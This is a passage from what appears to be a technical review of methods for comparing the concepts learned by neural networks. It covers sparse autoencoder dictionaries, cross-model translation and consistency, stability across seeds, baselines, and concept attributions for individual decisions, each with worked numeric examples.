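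A comparison on four species of maple shows more directly that neighbourhoods and decisions can be only loosely connected. The models were CLIP and a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Linear classifiers were 75.2% accurate with CLIP and 79.6% with the fine-tuned version. In the fine-tuned model's five grids, the most common species of each grid accounted for 43 of the 45 images, compared with 25 in CLIP's. On two of the fine-tuned model's grids, its classifier was also more accurate than CLIP's. It was right for seven of nine images on a grid of sugar maples, where CLIP's was right for five, and for eight on a grid of mostly silver maples, where CLIP's was right for four. Both classifiers did reasonably well on the two grids that Kondapaneni and colleagues chose to illustrate the comparison, which showed red maple leaves in autumn and silver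 maple leaves in mixed colours. Even the gap between eight and four could be chance, since four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

### Larger collections and single objects

RDX stores a number for every pair of inputs, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs, and Kondapaneni and colleagues used at most about 5,000 images. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, avoid this limit. They start from two tables, K₁ and K₂, of similarities between the same n inputs, and use the eigenvectors of (K₁ − K₂)/n. Each eigenvector assigns a weight to each input, and the inputs with large weights form a group.

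Suppose model 1 gives images 1 and 2 a similarity of 1 and model 2 gives them 0. Both models give images 3 and 4 a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0. Subtracting the tables cancels everything except the entries for images 1 and 2, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Its non-zero weights are on the two images that only model 1 groups together. Jalali and colleagues prove that a much smaller matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to n. They applied the method to ImageNet and COCO. Unlike RDX, the method uses the similarities themselves instead of ranks, so if one model gives higher similarities overall, that can look like a difference in grouping.

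Both methods treat an image as a single point, although a street scene may contain several cars, a bus and a cyclist. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) instead compute a separate vector for each labelled kind of object in each image, choosing the vector that best separates the object's area from the background in the activations. A single vector for "car" would average over all images, whereas these separate vectors can form several clusters, one for each sub-concept. In the object detector DETR, the clusters for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues used the clusters to find confusions within a model, but one could also check whether two models split "car" in the same way.

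### Concept profiles

Someone looking at a grid still has to work out what the nine images have in common. With a dictionary of named concepts, one can average each concept's coefficient over the members of the neighbourhood and subtract its average over the rest of the collection. These differences make up the neighbourhood's concept profile. The invented values below describe the neighbourhoods of one photograph of a maple leaf in two models, using the same dictionary for both.

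| Concept | Average in model A's neighbourhood | Average in model B's neighbourhood | Average in the rest of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Autumn colours | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deep notches | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Leaf" has the highest average in B's neighbourhood and ties for the highest in A's, but its average is the same in the rest of the data, so it doesn't explain either neighbourhood. A's profile is 0.6 for autumn colours and 0 for notches, while B's is 0 for autumn colours and 0.6 for notches. Model A seems to have grouped the leaf by colour and model B by shape.

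Like the SAE method that Kempf and colleagues tested, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this kind of subtraction to whole collections of text. The paper compared recent language models' answers to 1,000 prompts and found, among other differences, that one model clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often.

A neighbourhood's average can hide large differences between its members. *ISBC* (2026) grouped 127,600 text embeddings, each described by sixteen yes-or-no concepts, into clusters. It then computed the fraction of each concept's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that remained once the cluster was known. A value of 0 means that the cluster determines whether a document has the concept, and 1 means that it gives no information. This fraction averaged 0.58 with 32 clusters and 0.49 with 256. For a concept that half of the documents have, a value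 of 0.5 would arise if each cluster had it in either 11% or 89% of its documents. Clusters are informative about concepts, but a cluster's average profile is still wrong for a fair number of its members.

### Describing the difference between two sets in words

A profile can contain only concepts that are in the dictionary. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to generate candidate differences. Its method, VisDiff, draws 20 images from each set, captions them, and prompts GPT-4 for descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. It repeats this with other samples, since 20 images may not be representative. It then uses CLIP to measure how well each description fits every image in both sets.

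VisDiff ranks each suggestion by the probability that a random image from the first set fits it better than a random image from the second. If the fits are 0.30 and 0.26 in the first set and 0.28 and 0.20 in the second, the image from the first set fits better in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A suggestion true of only a few images gets a low score. In one of Dunlap and colleagues' examples, "birthday party" and "people posing for a picture" were both valid differences, but the latter separated the sets better.

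VisDiff was tested on 187 pairs of sets with a known difference. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, its first description scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%. GPT-4 graded each description as 0, 0.5 or 1, so these figures include partial credit.

The sets in this test had at least 100 images each, and small neighbourhoods are much harder to describe reliably. If a language model checked 1,000 independent properties, each true of half of all images, about two would be true of all nine images in a random grid by chance. Using CLIP to judge descriptions is also a problem when CLIP is one of the models being compared. If CLIP can't distinguish silver maples from red ones, it may reject a correct description of what the other model has learned.

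Later work changes the input to the language model. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) argues that descriptions of whole street scenes miss relevant differences because each scene contains so many objects. It therefore compares image patches in which a red box marks one object. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) first summarises each set as a graph and reports better descriptions for five of six cases in which VisDiff had failed. These cases were chosen because VisDiff failed on them, so the comparison would favour almost any alternative. *RadDiff* (2026) applies the two-stage scheme to radiology images.

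Kondapaneni and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to describe the maple grids and found its answers clear and helpful. The answers mentioned the shape and colour of the leaves, but also that someone was holding them or had photographed them on a flat surface. As with names for dictionary entries, such descriptions need testing on new images. The researchers asked only for the features that the images in each grid shared, so the answers don't explain why the other model separates those images. Giving VisDiff the neighbourhoods of the same image in both models would allow a closer comparison.

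### Near examples and influential examples

A model can place a new image near a training image that has little influence on the model's output for the new image. A training example's influence on an output is how that output would change if the model had been trained without the example. Suppose a training set contains fifty nearly identical photographs of a spider. All fifty lie close to a new photograph of that spider, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because the other 49 remain. An image that was never in the training set has no influence, however near it is.

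Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, developed a method based on position in the representation. SimplEx approximates an input's activation h as a mixture of the activations of known examples, which they call the corpus:

h ≈ Σ w_c h_c, with every w_c ≥ 0 and Σ w_c = 1

If the corpus activations are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), then the activation (1, 2) is a mixture of them with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Averaging its two nearest neighbours, (0, 0) and (0, 4), gives (0, 2), which is off by 1. SimplEx requires a linear head so that the same weights also apply to the outputs. If the head computes h₁ + 2h₂, the three examples give 0, 4 and 8, and their mixture is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, the same as the output for (1, 2).

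Some activations lie outside the region that the corpus spans. The best mixture for (3, 3) is (2, 2), which leaves a distance of about 1.4. This distance, called the corpus residual, is a sign that the corpus can't explain the input. Crabbé and colleagues tested the residual by training a model on American patients to predict deaths from prostate cancer, then giving it a mixture of American and British patients. With an American corpus, the residual picked out the British patients more reliably than distances based on nearest neighbours.

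The corpus doesn't have to come from the training set, so a doctor can choose patients they know, but the explanation depends on that choice. For one British patient whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, the American corpus supplied similar patients whose outcomes it had predicted correctly. With a British corpus, the patient with the most weight was one whose outcome it had also predicted wrongly. The weights clearly don't measure the examples' influence on the model, since it had learned nothing from the British patients, but whether such examples are good reasons for a decision is a separate question.

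Researchers could use the same corpus to compare two models, because a weight for patient 17 refers to the same patient in both. Several mixtures may fit an activation equally well, so the comparison would need to account for this.

### Comparing models by the training data they rely on

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare models by influence. They train many models on random subsets S of the training set and record the output for a test image x each time. They then fit a linear approximation, called a datamodel:

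f(x, S) ≈ Σ θᵢ, summed over the training examples i in S

The weight θᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the output for x. A second training method gives another list of weights for the same examples, so the two lists can be compared without first matching their entries. The approach even works for decision trees, which have no activations to compare.

Shah and colleagues scale each list to length 1 and subtract from the first the part that points in the same direction as the second. If the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.8), so the first training method relies on example 2 in a way that the second doesn't. Principal component analysis then finds patterns in these remainders that recur across many test images. The researchers look at the test images that show a pattern most strongly, guess which feature they share and test whether adding it to other images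 changes the models' outputs.

One comparison used image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. One pattern it found involved spiders on webs. Overlaying a web on other images raised confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points in models trained with augmentation, and by about 1 point in models trained without it. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, but it also made the models rely more on a background cue.

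In another, they compared bird classifiers with and without pretraining on ImageNet. Adding a yellow patch made the models without pretraining about 12 points more confident that a picture showed a land bird, but slightly lowered the confidence of the pretrained models. Adding a human face to the background had a smaller effect. It raised the pretrained models' confidence by up to 4 points and left that of the other models nearly unchanged. CLIP's captions included "yellow" and "canary" for the images behind the first finding, and "florists" and "faces" for those behind the second. Without the follow-up experiment, "florists" would have been as plausible a description of the second group as "faces".

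Unlike RDX's grids, these edits directly test the effect on outputs. ModelDiff also compares training methods by averaging over many models, so it leaves out differences that come from one model's random starting point. Its main drawback is that training so many models takes too much compute for most large ones. *TRAK* (2023) estimates the influence of training examples with less compute, and it recovered similar differences in the augmentation experiment.

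A third comparison, of classifiers for small images, found influential training examples that were not necessarily near the test images they affected. The two groups of models differed only in learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). One pattern in the comparison picked out test images of dogs with two-coloured coats. For models trained with a low learning rate and large batches, the training examples that influenced these predictions included black-and-white pictures from other classes. Adding a small black-and-white patch to other images raised these models' confidence in "dog" by 14 points, compared with 9 points for the other group. A search among a dog's nearest neighbours in a late layer could easily have missed those pictures, because classes tend to lie apart there.

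## How can one test whether two models share a concept?

One can match the two models' dictionaries by correlation to test whether a concept responds similarly in both, a property that Dhimoila and colleagues call concept consistency. A universal SAE is instead designed for translation, meaning that one model's code can be used to reconstruct the other model's activation. Dhimoila and colleagues show that a pair of dictionaries can have either property without the other. Both tests need baselines, because two dictionaries for the same model can differ, and a dictionary for an untrained network can look meaningful.

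### Translation and concept consistency

Suppose that each of two models has a dictionary with an encoder E and a decoder D, and that entry 5 of one dictionary should mean the same as entry 5 of the other. For one input, the models produce the activations x₁ and x₂. Translation from model 1 to model 2 is perfect if D₂(E₁(x₁)) = x₂. Concept consistency is perfect if E₁(x₁) = E₂(x₂). The losses measure how far the dictionaries are from this:

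L_translation = average of ‖D₂(E₁(x₁)) − x₂‖²

L_consistency = average of ‖E₁(x₁) − E₂(x₂)‖²

Both losses need paired inputs, such as one photograph shown to two vision models, or a photograph and its caption. Without pairs, one can still compare whole collections. The distributional version of translation requires the translated activations to have the same distribution as model 2's real ones, and the distributional version of consistency requires the two models' codes to have the same distribution. To measure a mismatch, Dhimoila and colleagues project both collections onto a direction u and compute

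L_u = ∫ |φ₁(t) − φ₂(t)|² w(t) dt

where φ₁(t) is the average of e^(itp) over the projected values p of the first collection, φ₂(t) is the same average for the second, and w is a weighting function. L_u is 0 if the projected values have the same distribution. For translation, the loss averages L_u over random directions. For consistency, it uses one direction per concept, and so compares how often and how strongly each concept is active.

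Dictionaries that agree on every input also agree in distribution, but dictionaries that agree in distribution can differ on individual inputs. In the four-image example, suppose model A's two coefficients are the colour and shape numbers, and model B's are the colour and stripes numbers. Both models produce (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) once each, so their distributions are identical, although the second coefficient represents shape in A and stripes in B.

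### How translation can succeed with mismatched concepts

If each dictionary rebuilds its own model's activations perfectly, consistency implies translation, because equal codes give D₂(E₁(x₁)) = D₂(E₂(x₂)) = x₂. The converse also requires D₂ to be injective, meaning that it never turns two different codes into the same activation. Without this assumption, D₂ could turn both E₁(x₁) and E₂(x₂) into x₂ even though the codes differ.

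A linear decoder with more entries than the layer has neurons can't be injective for all codes. But SAE codes are sparse, so the decoder only needs to map different codes with at most k active concepts to different activations. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call this the spark condition in *Position*.

Training for translation can leave the same concept at different entries in the two models' dictionaries. Suppose "stripes" starts at entry 5 in model 1's dictionary and entry 1,207 in model 2's. Training can lower the translation loss by giving each decoder a second copy of its own "stripes" vector, at the entry the other model uses. If that vector is (0.6, 0.8) in model 2 and both encoders give stripes a coefficient of 3, then D₂ returns (1.8, 2.4) whichever of the two entries is active. The translation loss is 0, but the codes have no active entry in common, and the consistency loss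 is 3² + 3² = 18. Dhimoila and colleagues argue that training can get stuck in this state because nothing in the loss penalises the second copy.

Consistency does not guarantee accurate translation either, because real dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly and their codes match only approximately. The consistency loss can also fall without any improvement in translation. With linear encoders and decoders, dividing all coefficients by ten and making the decoder vectors ten times longer cuts the loss to a hundredth of its value but leaves every reconstruction and translation unchanged.

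Tests on artificial data with known concepts support the theory. In one test, the dictionaries had 3,072 entries for activations of 384 dimensions, so the decoder couldn't be injective. Dictionaries trained for translation scored 0.99 on translation and 0.00 on consistency. Those trained for consistency scored 0.98 on translation and 0.99 on consistency, as expected when reconstruction is nearly perfect. A smaller test used 56 entries for 64 dimensions, few enough for an injective decoder. Each model had 32 true concepts, 8 of them shared. Training for translation put 97.5% of the shared concepts at the same entry in both dictionaries, compared with 2.5% without it. The dictionaries still recovered 98.8% of the concepts exclusive to one model, although the variance they explained fell from 99% to 85%.

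### The InterVenchA benchmark

Because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model, Dhimoila and colleagues built InterVenchA, a benchmark that tests whether operations on a concept in one model carry over to another. In its sparse probing test, a classifier learns a task in model 1 using only a few dictionary entries and is then tested in model 2 with the same weights on the same entries. The classifier is a weighted sum of decoder vectors in the translation test and takes the coefficients as input in the consistency test. In the stripes example, a classifier that uses entry 5 passes the translation test because D₂ has a "stripes" vector there, but fails the consistency test because E₂ activates entry 1,207 for stripes.

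Two further tests also exist in both versions. The unlearning test removes the concepts that matter for recognising attributes of faces and checks whether the model can still classify ImageNet photographs. Targeted perturbation does the same for a group of ten ImageNet classes and the remaining classes. Each score is a product, so a removal that achieves 80% of the intended loss and preserves 90% of the other ability scores 0.72. The translation score also includes the variance explained in the translated activations and their faithfulness, here meaning how well model 2 performs when it receives translated activations instead of its own. (This last test resembles the replacement test of Kondapaneni and colleagues.)

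Dhimoila and colleagues trained dictionaries on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the three models Thasarathan and colleagues had used, and added different losses to the ordinary reconstruction loss.

| Added loss | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Translation and consistency | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Distributional translation | 0.524 | 0.000 |
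| Distributional consistency | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Both distributional losses | 0.143 | 0.000 |

The translation score of 0.140 after training for consistency is effectively zero, because unaligned dictionaries score 0.137. All of that score comes from the faithfulness test, on which unaligned dictionaries already score 0.69. Training for translation produces some consistency, but much less than training for consistency does. The pattern was similar for the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the translation and consistency scores were 0.66 and 0.31 after training for translation, and 0.23 and 0.67 after training for consistency.

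The 0.602 is harder to interpret because, in the same run, classifiers that read a vision model's own codes scored 0, and it is unclear how such classifiers could work in another model. When Dhimoila and colleagues used both losses, the classifiers also worked within each model, though not very well (0.32, compared with 0.76 without any alignment loss).

They also tried cycle consistency, which translates an activation to the other model and back and checks whether it returns unchanged. It needs no pairs, but a translation that swaps "red" and "stripes" in each direction would pass. Training for it gave scores of 0.072 and 0.000. It was also misleading as a measure, because the round trip explained 40–60% of the variance for nearly all the dictionaries, aligned or not, but only 12% for the dictionaries trained for translation, which translated well.

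### Pooled codes, separate codes and a few pairs

The Coupled SAE (CoSAE) of Dhimoila and colleagues uses an ordinary SAE for each model and combines all four alignment losses. It applies the two distributional losses to every input and the other two only to paired inputs. It scored 0.732 on translation and 0.795 on consistency when one input in 100 was paired, and 0.602 and 0.544 when one in 1,000 was.

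Using 1% of the pairs thus gave a better consistency score than using all of them without the distributional losses (0.619). This may be because applying the consistency loss to every input damages the codes. Classifiers applied to a model's own codes scored 0.75 with 1% of the pairs, more than twice as much as with all of them. However, 1% of the pairs is still about 12,000 photographs. The test was also favourable because the "unpaired" inputs were the same photographs in shuffled order, so the two collections had exactly the same content, which would not be true of unrelated collections of pictures and texts.

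The comparison with older methods shows how much depends on the way one reads out a code.

| Method | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, pooled code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, separate codes | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Coupled SAE, 1% paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

A crosscoder adds up its encoders' outputs, so both models have the same code by construction. If model 1's encoder contributes 3 to "stripes" and model 2's contributes 0, the pooled coefficient is 3 for both models. When used separately, the encoders disagree completely. So finding a concept in the shared code is not evidence that each model's activation would reveal it on its own. But the fall to 0.000 may overstate the disagreement, because training never required the encoders to work separately.

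The Universal SAE is trained for translation and translates as well as the Coupled SAE. Its consistency score is twice the 0.217 that Dhimoila and colleagues got when they trained for translation themselves, so the details of training matter as well as the choice of loss.

### Can people recognise the matches?

Since InterVenchA relies on classifiers, Dhimoila and colleagues checked it against human judgment. Eight volunteers, recruited from among colleagues and relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the images that most activated an entry in one model and chose which of two other sets of images was more similar. One set came from the entry with the same number in a second model, and the other came from a random entry in that second model.

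For dictionaries trained without alignment, people chose the same-numbered entry 51.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. For aligned dictionaries, they chose it 58.6% of the time when a classifier using the entry failed in the second model and 66.5% when it succeeded. The benchmark result is therefore related to whether people can see the match. But people would also score about 66.5% if they recognised the match in a third of the trials and guessed in the rest. The results also varied far more between concepts than between participants, so a good average score can include many concepts whose match nobody would recognise.

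### The same model with another seed

A concept of model 1 may lack a partner in model 2's dictionary only because that dictionary missed it. Training a second dictionary on the same model shows how often this occurs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because the two dictionaries describe the same activation space, they could compare the vectors directly. They paired the entries one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less).

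The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for the language model Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 entries each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was almost unrelated. An entry's clear meaning therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same concept.

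Other studies report better agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Song and colleagues, who argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched entries of TopK SAEs. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold. Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that two dictionaries are identical, apart from order and scale, if both satisfy the spark condition and rebuild a suitable set of activations without error. But real SAEs always leave some error, and the set contains 940,800 activations even for a dictionary of 16 entries with 3 active at a time.

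Overlap depends heavily on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of entries matched between runs of an SAE with only 15 entries.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. By a looser criterion that used only decoder vectors, entries reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average. About half the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. After longer training, on 10 billion tokens, this unstable group still made up about 8% of entries.

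Removing stable entries impaired the rebuilding of activations much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable entries weren't pure noise, because those from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another. The same would happen with the circle of weekdays, since the three entries that represent it can start anywhere on the circle. Two runs would then differ when compared entry by entry, but not when compared by subspace.

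### Do Archetypal SAEs solve the problem?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made dictionaries more stable by tying their entries to real activations. They first summarise the activations by 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W has non-negative weights that add up to 1. If two centres are (2, 0) and (0, 2), an entry with weights 0.75 and 0.25 is (1.5, 0.5). The matrix Λ allows small departures from these averages, because 32,000 centres can't cover everything that the original activations span.

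On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched entries of different runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89%. Some of this gain may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, every entry starts at one of the cluster centres and Λ starts at zero, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Their entries would match perfectly even if training changed nothing.

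A second experiment is therefore more informative. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether single dictionary entries could be used to detect which objects were present. Always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the set. On DINOv2's activations, the TopK SAE was right 81% of the time and the relaxed archetypal SAE 94%. The archetypal constraint seems to help find real parts of the input, at least when the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are objects.

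### Concepts in untrained networks

Even a stable dictionary may describe the inputs more than anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. A language model described what activated each dictionary entry, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the entry's activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even repetitions of a word had different vectors, the scores fell to near chance.

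A random network can preserve patterns that are already in text. The word "the" enters it as the same vector each time, so an SAE can find an entry for "the" even if the network has learned no English. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that those entries represent more abstract concepts.

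In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. SAEs restricted in these ways scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The researchers suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting values, which, if true, would help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries.

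They also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered only 7–9%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent concepts. Two models' dictionaries could therefore agree well on common concepts but provide hardly any evidence about whether the models share a rare one.

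Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained from random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable entries disappeared, although the automatic descriptions could still score well.

### Baselines for a claim of sharing

These results suggest three baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for a match or a missing match. Each baseline must use the same extraction method and matching rule as the comparison. In this invented example, a researcher counts how many of model A's concepts have a match.

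| Comparison | Concepts of A with a match |
|---|---|
| Models A and B | 40% |
| Two dictionaries for A, with different seeds | 50% |
| A and B, with the inputs shuffled | 2% |
| A and an untrained copy of B | 15% |

The second dictionary for A shows how much agreement the method can find when the models are identical. That agreement is 50%, so the 60% of A's concepts without a match in B can't all be exclusive to A. Most of them would probably have lacked a match even if B had been a copy of A. Attributing a difference to B's architecture or training data also requires a comparison with a copy of A trained from another starting point, because two such copies may differ in their concepts.

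Shuffling the inputs of one model shows how many matches arise by chance, provided the researcher repeats the whole search for partners after each shuffle. With 1,000 inputs, the best of 6,000 unrelated concepts would typically correlate with a given concept at about 0.12, even if all the coefficients were normally distributed, and rare concepts can reach much higher values by coincidence. The researcher also has to repeat any search over layers after each shuffle, as in the calibration of Gröger and colleagues, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses.

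Two different concepts can pass this test if they are related. In one of Dhimoila and colleagues' artificial experiments, the two models shared all 32 concepts, but their dictionaries, trained separately, numbered them differently. On average, about 26 of the 32 same-numbered pairs correlated more than shuffling could explain, although they stood for different concepts. Each input had exactly four active concepts, so the presence of one made the others slightly less likely, and with 20,000 inputs even weak correlations are detectable. Anyone claiming that two models share a concept should therefore also report how strong the match is.

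The untrained network shows what the inputs and the architecture contribute. The 15% in the example aren't false matches, since an untrained network may have a direction for "the", but they are no evidence that training led A and B to the same concepts. Lan and colleagues included this baseline for Pythia-70M, comparing its SAEs with SAEs trained on a randomised version of the model.

Mahner and colleagues' study of 162 vision models used repeated extractions, shuffled images and untrained networks. Dhimoila and colleagues trained with only the distributional losses, which is a good substitute for shuffling pairs because it uses no pairing, and the consistency score was 0.000. But they report no InterVenchA scores for an untrained network, so we don't know how close to 0.795 a Coupled SAE would come if one of its models had random weights.

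## How is a concept's part in one decision measured?

Two models may share the concept "stripes" and both label a photograph "zebra" without stripes affecting either answer. An explanation of a single decision must therefore distinguish whether the concept is present in the representation, whether the head uses it, and whether the decision would change without it.

### Presence, use and dependence

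Suppose two systems use the same encoder, which gives a photograph a coefficient of 0.8 for stripes and 0.6 for grass. Each system has its own head, which multiplies the two coefficients by weights, adds the results and outputs "zebra" if the total exceeds 0.5. Head A uses weights of 1.0 for stripes and 0.1 for grass, and head B uses 0.1 for stripes and 1.0 for grass.

| | From stripes | From grass | Score | Score without stripes | Answer without stripes |
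|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Not zebra |
| Head B | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Zebra |

Stripes are equally present for both heads because the coefficient comes from the encoder. Both heads use stripes, B only slightly, but only A's answer depends on them.

Whether a decision depends on a concept varies with the threshold and with the other concepts in the picture. If B's threshold were 0.65, its answer would also change without stripes, although stripes would contribute no more to its score than before. A head that gave both concepts a weight of 1.0 would score 1.4. Both concepts would contribute heavily, but the decision would depend on neither alone, because the head would still answer "zebra" without stripes (0.6) or without grass (0.8).

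*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, uses a dictionary of 32,000 entries to compare linear heads for three tasks, all on the DINOv2 encoder. The entries that mattered most for segmentation, which outlines objects, were active along object boundaries. Those that mattered most for estimating depth responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Classification used a larger part of the dictionary, probably because its head has more outputs. These results are averages over many images, so they don't show what a head used for any one image.

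A concept can also be present in a network without being useful. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had no relation to the right answer. The network classified every test image correctly, yet a linear classifier could predict the colour from its activations. TCAV's class score wrongly marked colour as significant in two of the three layers.

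### Contributions under a linear head

With a linear head, it is possible to calculate each concept's contribution exactly. If A ≈ UW is the factorisation of the activation matrix, a single activation is

a = Σ uᵢwᵢ + e

where uᵢ is the coefficient of concept i, wᵢ is its vector and e is the part that the dictionary doesn't rebuild. A linear head computes the score s = a · q + b, where q is its list of weights and b is a constant. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

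s = b + Σ uᵢ(wᵢ · q) + e · q

Concept i contributes uᵢ(wᵢ · q) to the score, where uᵢ is its coefficient and wᵢ · q is the effective weight the head gives its direction. The last term, e · q, is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. In the zebra example, the effective weights are 1.0 and 0.1, and b and e are zero.

Even a small reconstruction error can matter, as it did in Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4. In the earlier example, the SAE reconstructed the activation (2, 1.88, 2.34) as 2 times "red" plus 3 times "stripes", with an error of (0, 0.08, −0.06). For a head with q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and b = 0, "red" contributes 0.2 and "stripes" 1.5. Their sum is exactly the head's score, because the error is perpendicular to q. For a head with q = (0, 4, −3) and the same b, both concepts contribute 0, but the score is 0.5. All of this score comes from the error, which makes up less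 than 0.1% of the activation's squared length. A list of concept contributions is therefore hard to judge unless the error's contribution, e · q, is reported with it.

### When the head is not linear

If the concepts come from an earlier layer, the rest of the network acts as the head and is usually not linear. The effect of stripes can then depend on what else is present. Let h(u) be the score for the activation rebuilt from the coefficients u. Removal measures how much the score falls when one coefficient becomes zero:

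h(u) − h(u with uᵢ = 0)

Concept integrated gradients instead raise all the coefficients together from zero to their actual values, and add up the part of the score gained through concept i along the way:

uᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂h/∂uᵢ)(αu) dα

The two measures agree for a linear head. The following table shows their values for stripes with three different heads, where the coefficients are s = 0.8 for stripes and g = 0.6 for grass.

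| Head | Score | Removal of stripes | Integrated gradients for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A: s + 0.1g | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both needed: s × g | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Either is enough: s + g, but at most 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Integrated gradients divide the whole score between the concepts, so in the second row grass receives the other 0.24. Removal gives 0.48 for each concept, which adds up to twice the score, because removing either one makes the product zero. In the third row, removal gives 0.40 for stripes and 0.20 for grass, which leaves 0.40 of the score unassigned. The ordinary gradient would be zero for both concepts in this row, because the score is at its maximum and a small change in either coefficient has no effect.

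With a threshold of 0.5, the third head would still output "zebra" without stripes, although integrated gradients attribute more than half of the score to stripes. Integrated gradients therefore measure how much the head uses a concept, while removing the concept tests whether the decision depends on it.

The two can also give the same result for a nonlinear head, depending on the starting point. Schrouff and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a concept activation vector v, moving from a baseline activation a′ to the actual activation a. If the baseline is a − λv, only the concept changes along the path, and the result is the score at a minus the score at a′, as with removal. If the baseline is the activation for a white or black picture, other concepts also change along the path and affect the result. The scores for separate concept vectors also need not add up to the change in the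 output.

On the coloured bars, this method gave colour a score close to zero. Orientation scored about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones. Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would call each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time without an explanation, 65% with concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw the scores for each picture. However, the scores measure changes in the predicted probability of "zebra", so large scores may have revealed the classifier's answer without helping participants understand it. On the 11 pictures the model got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

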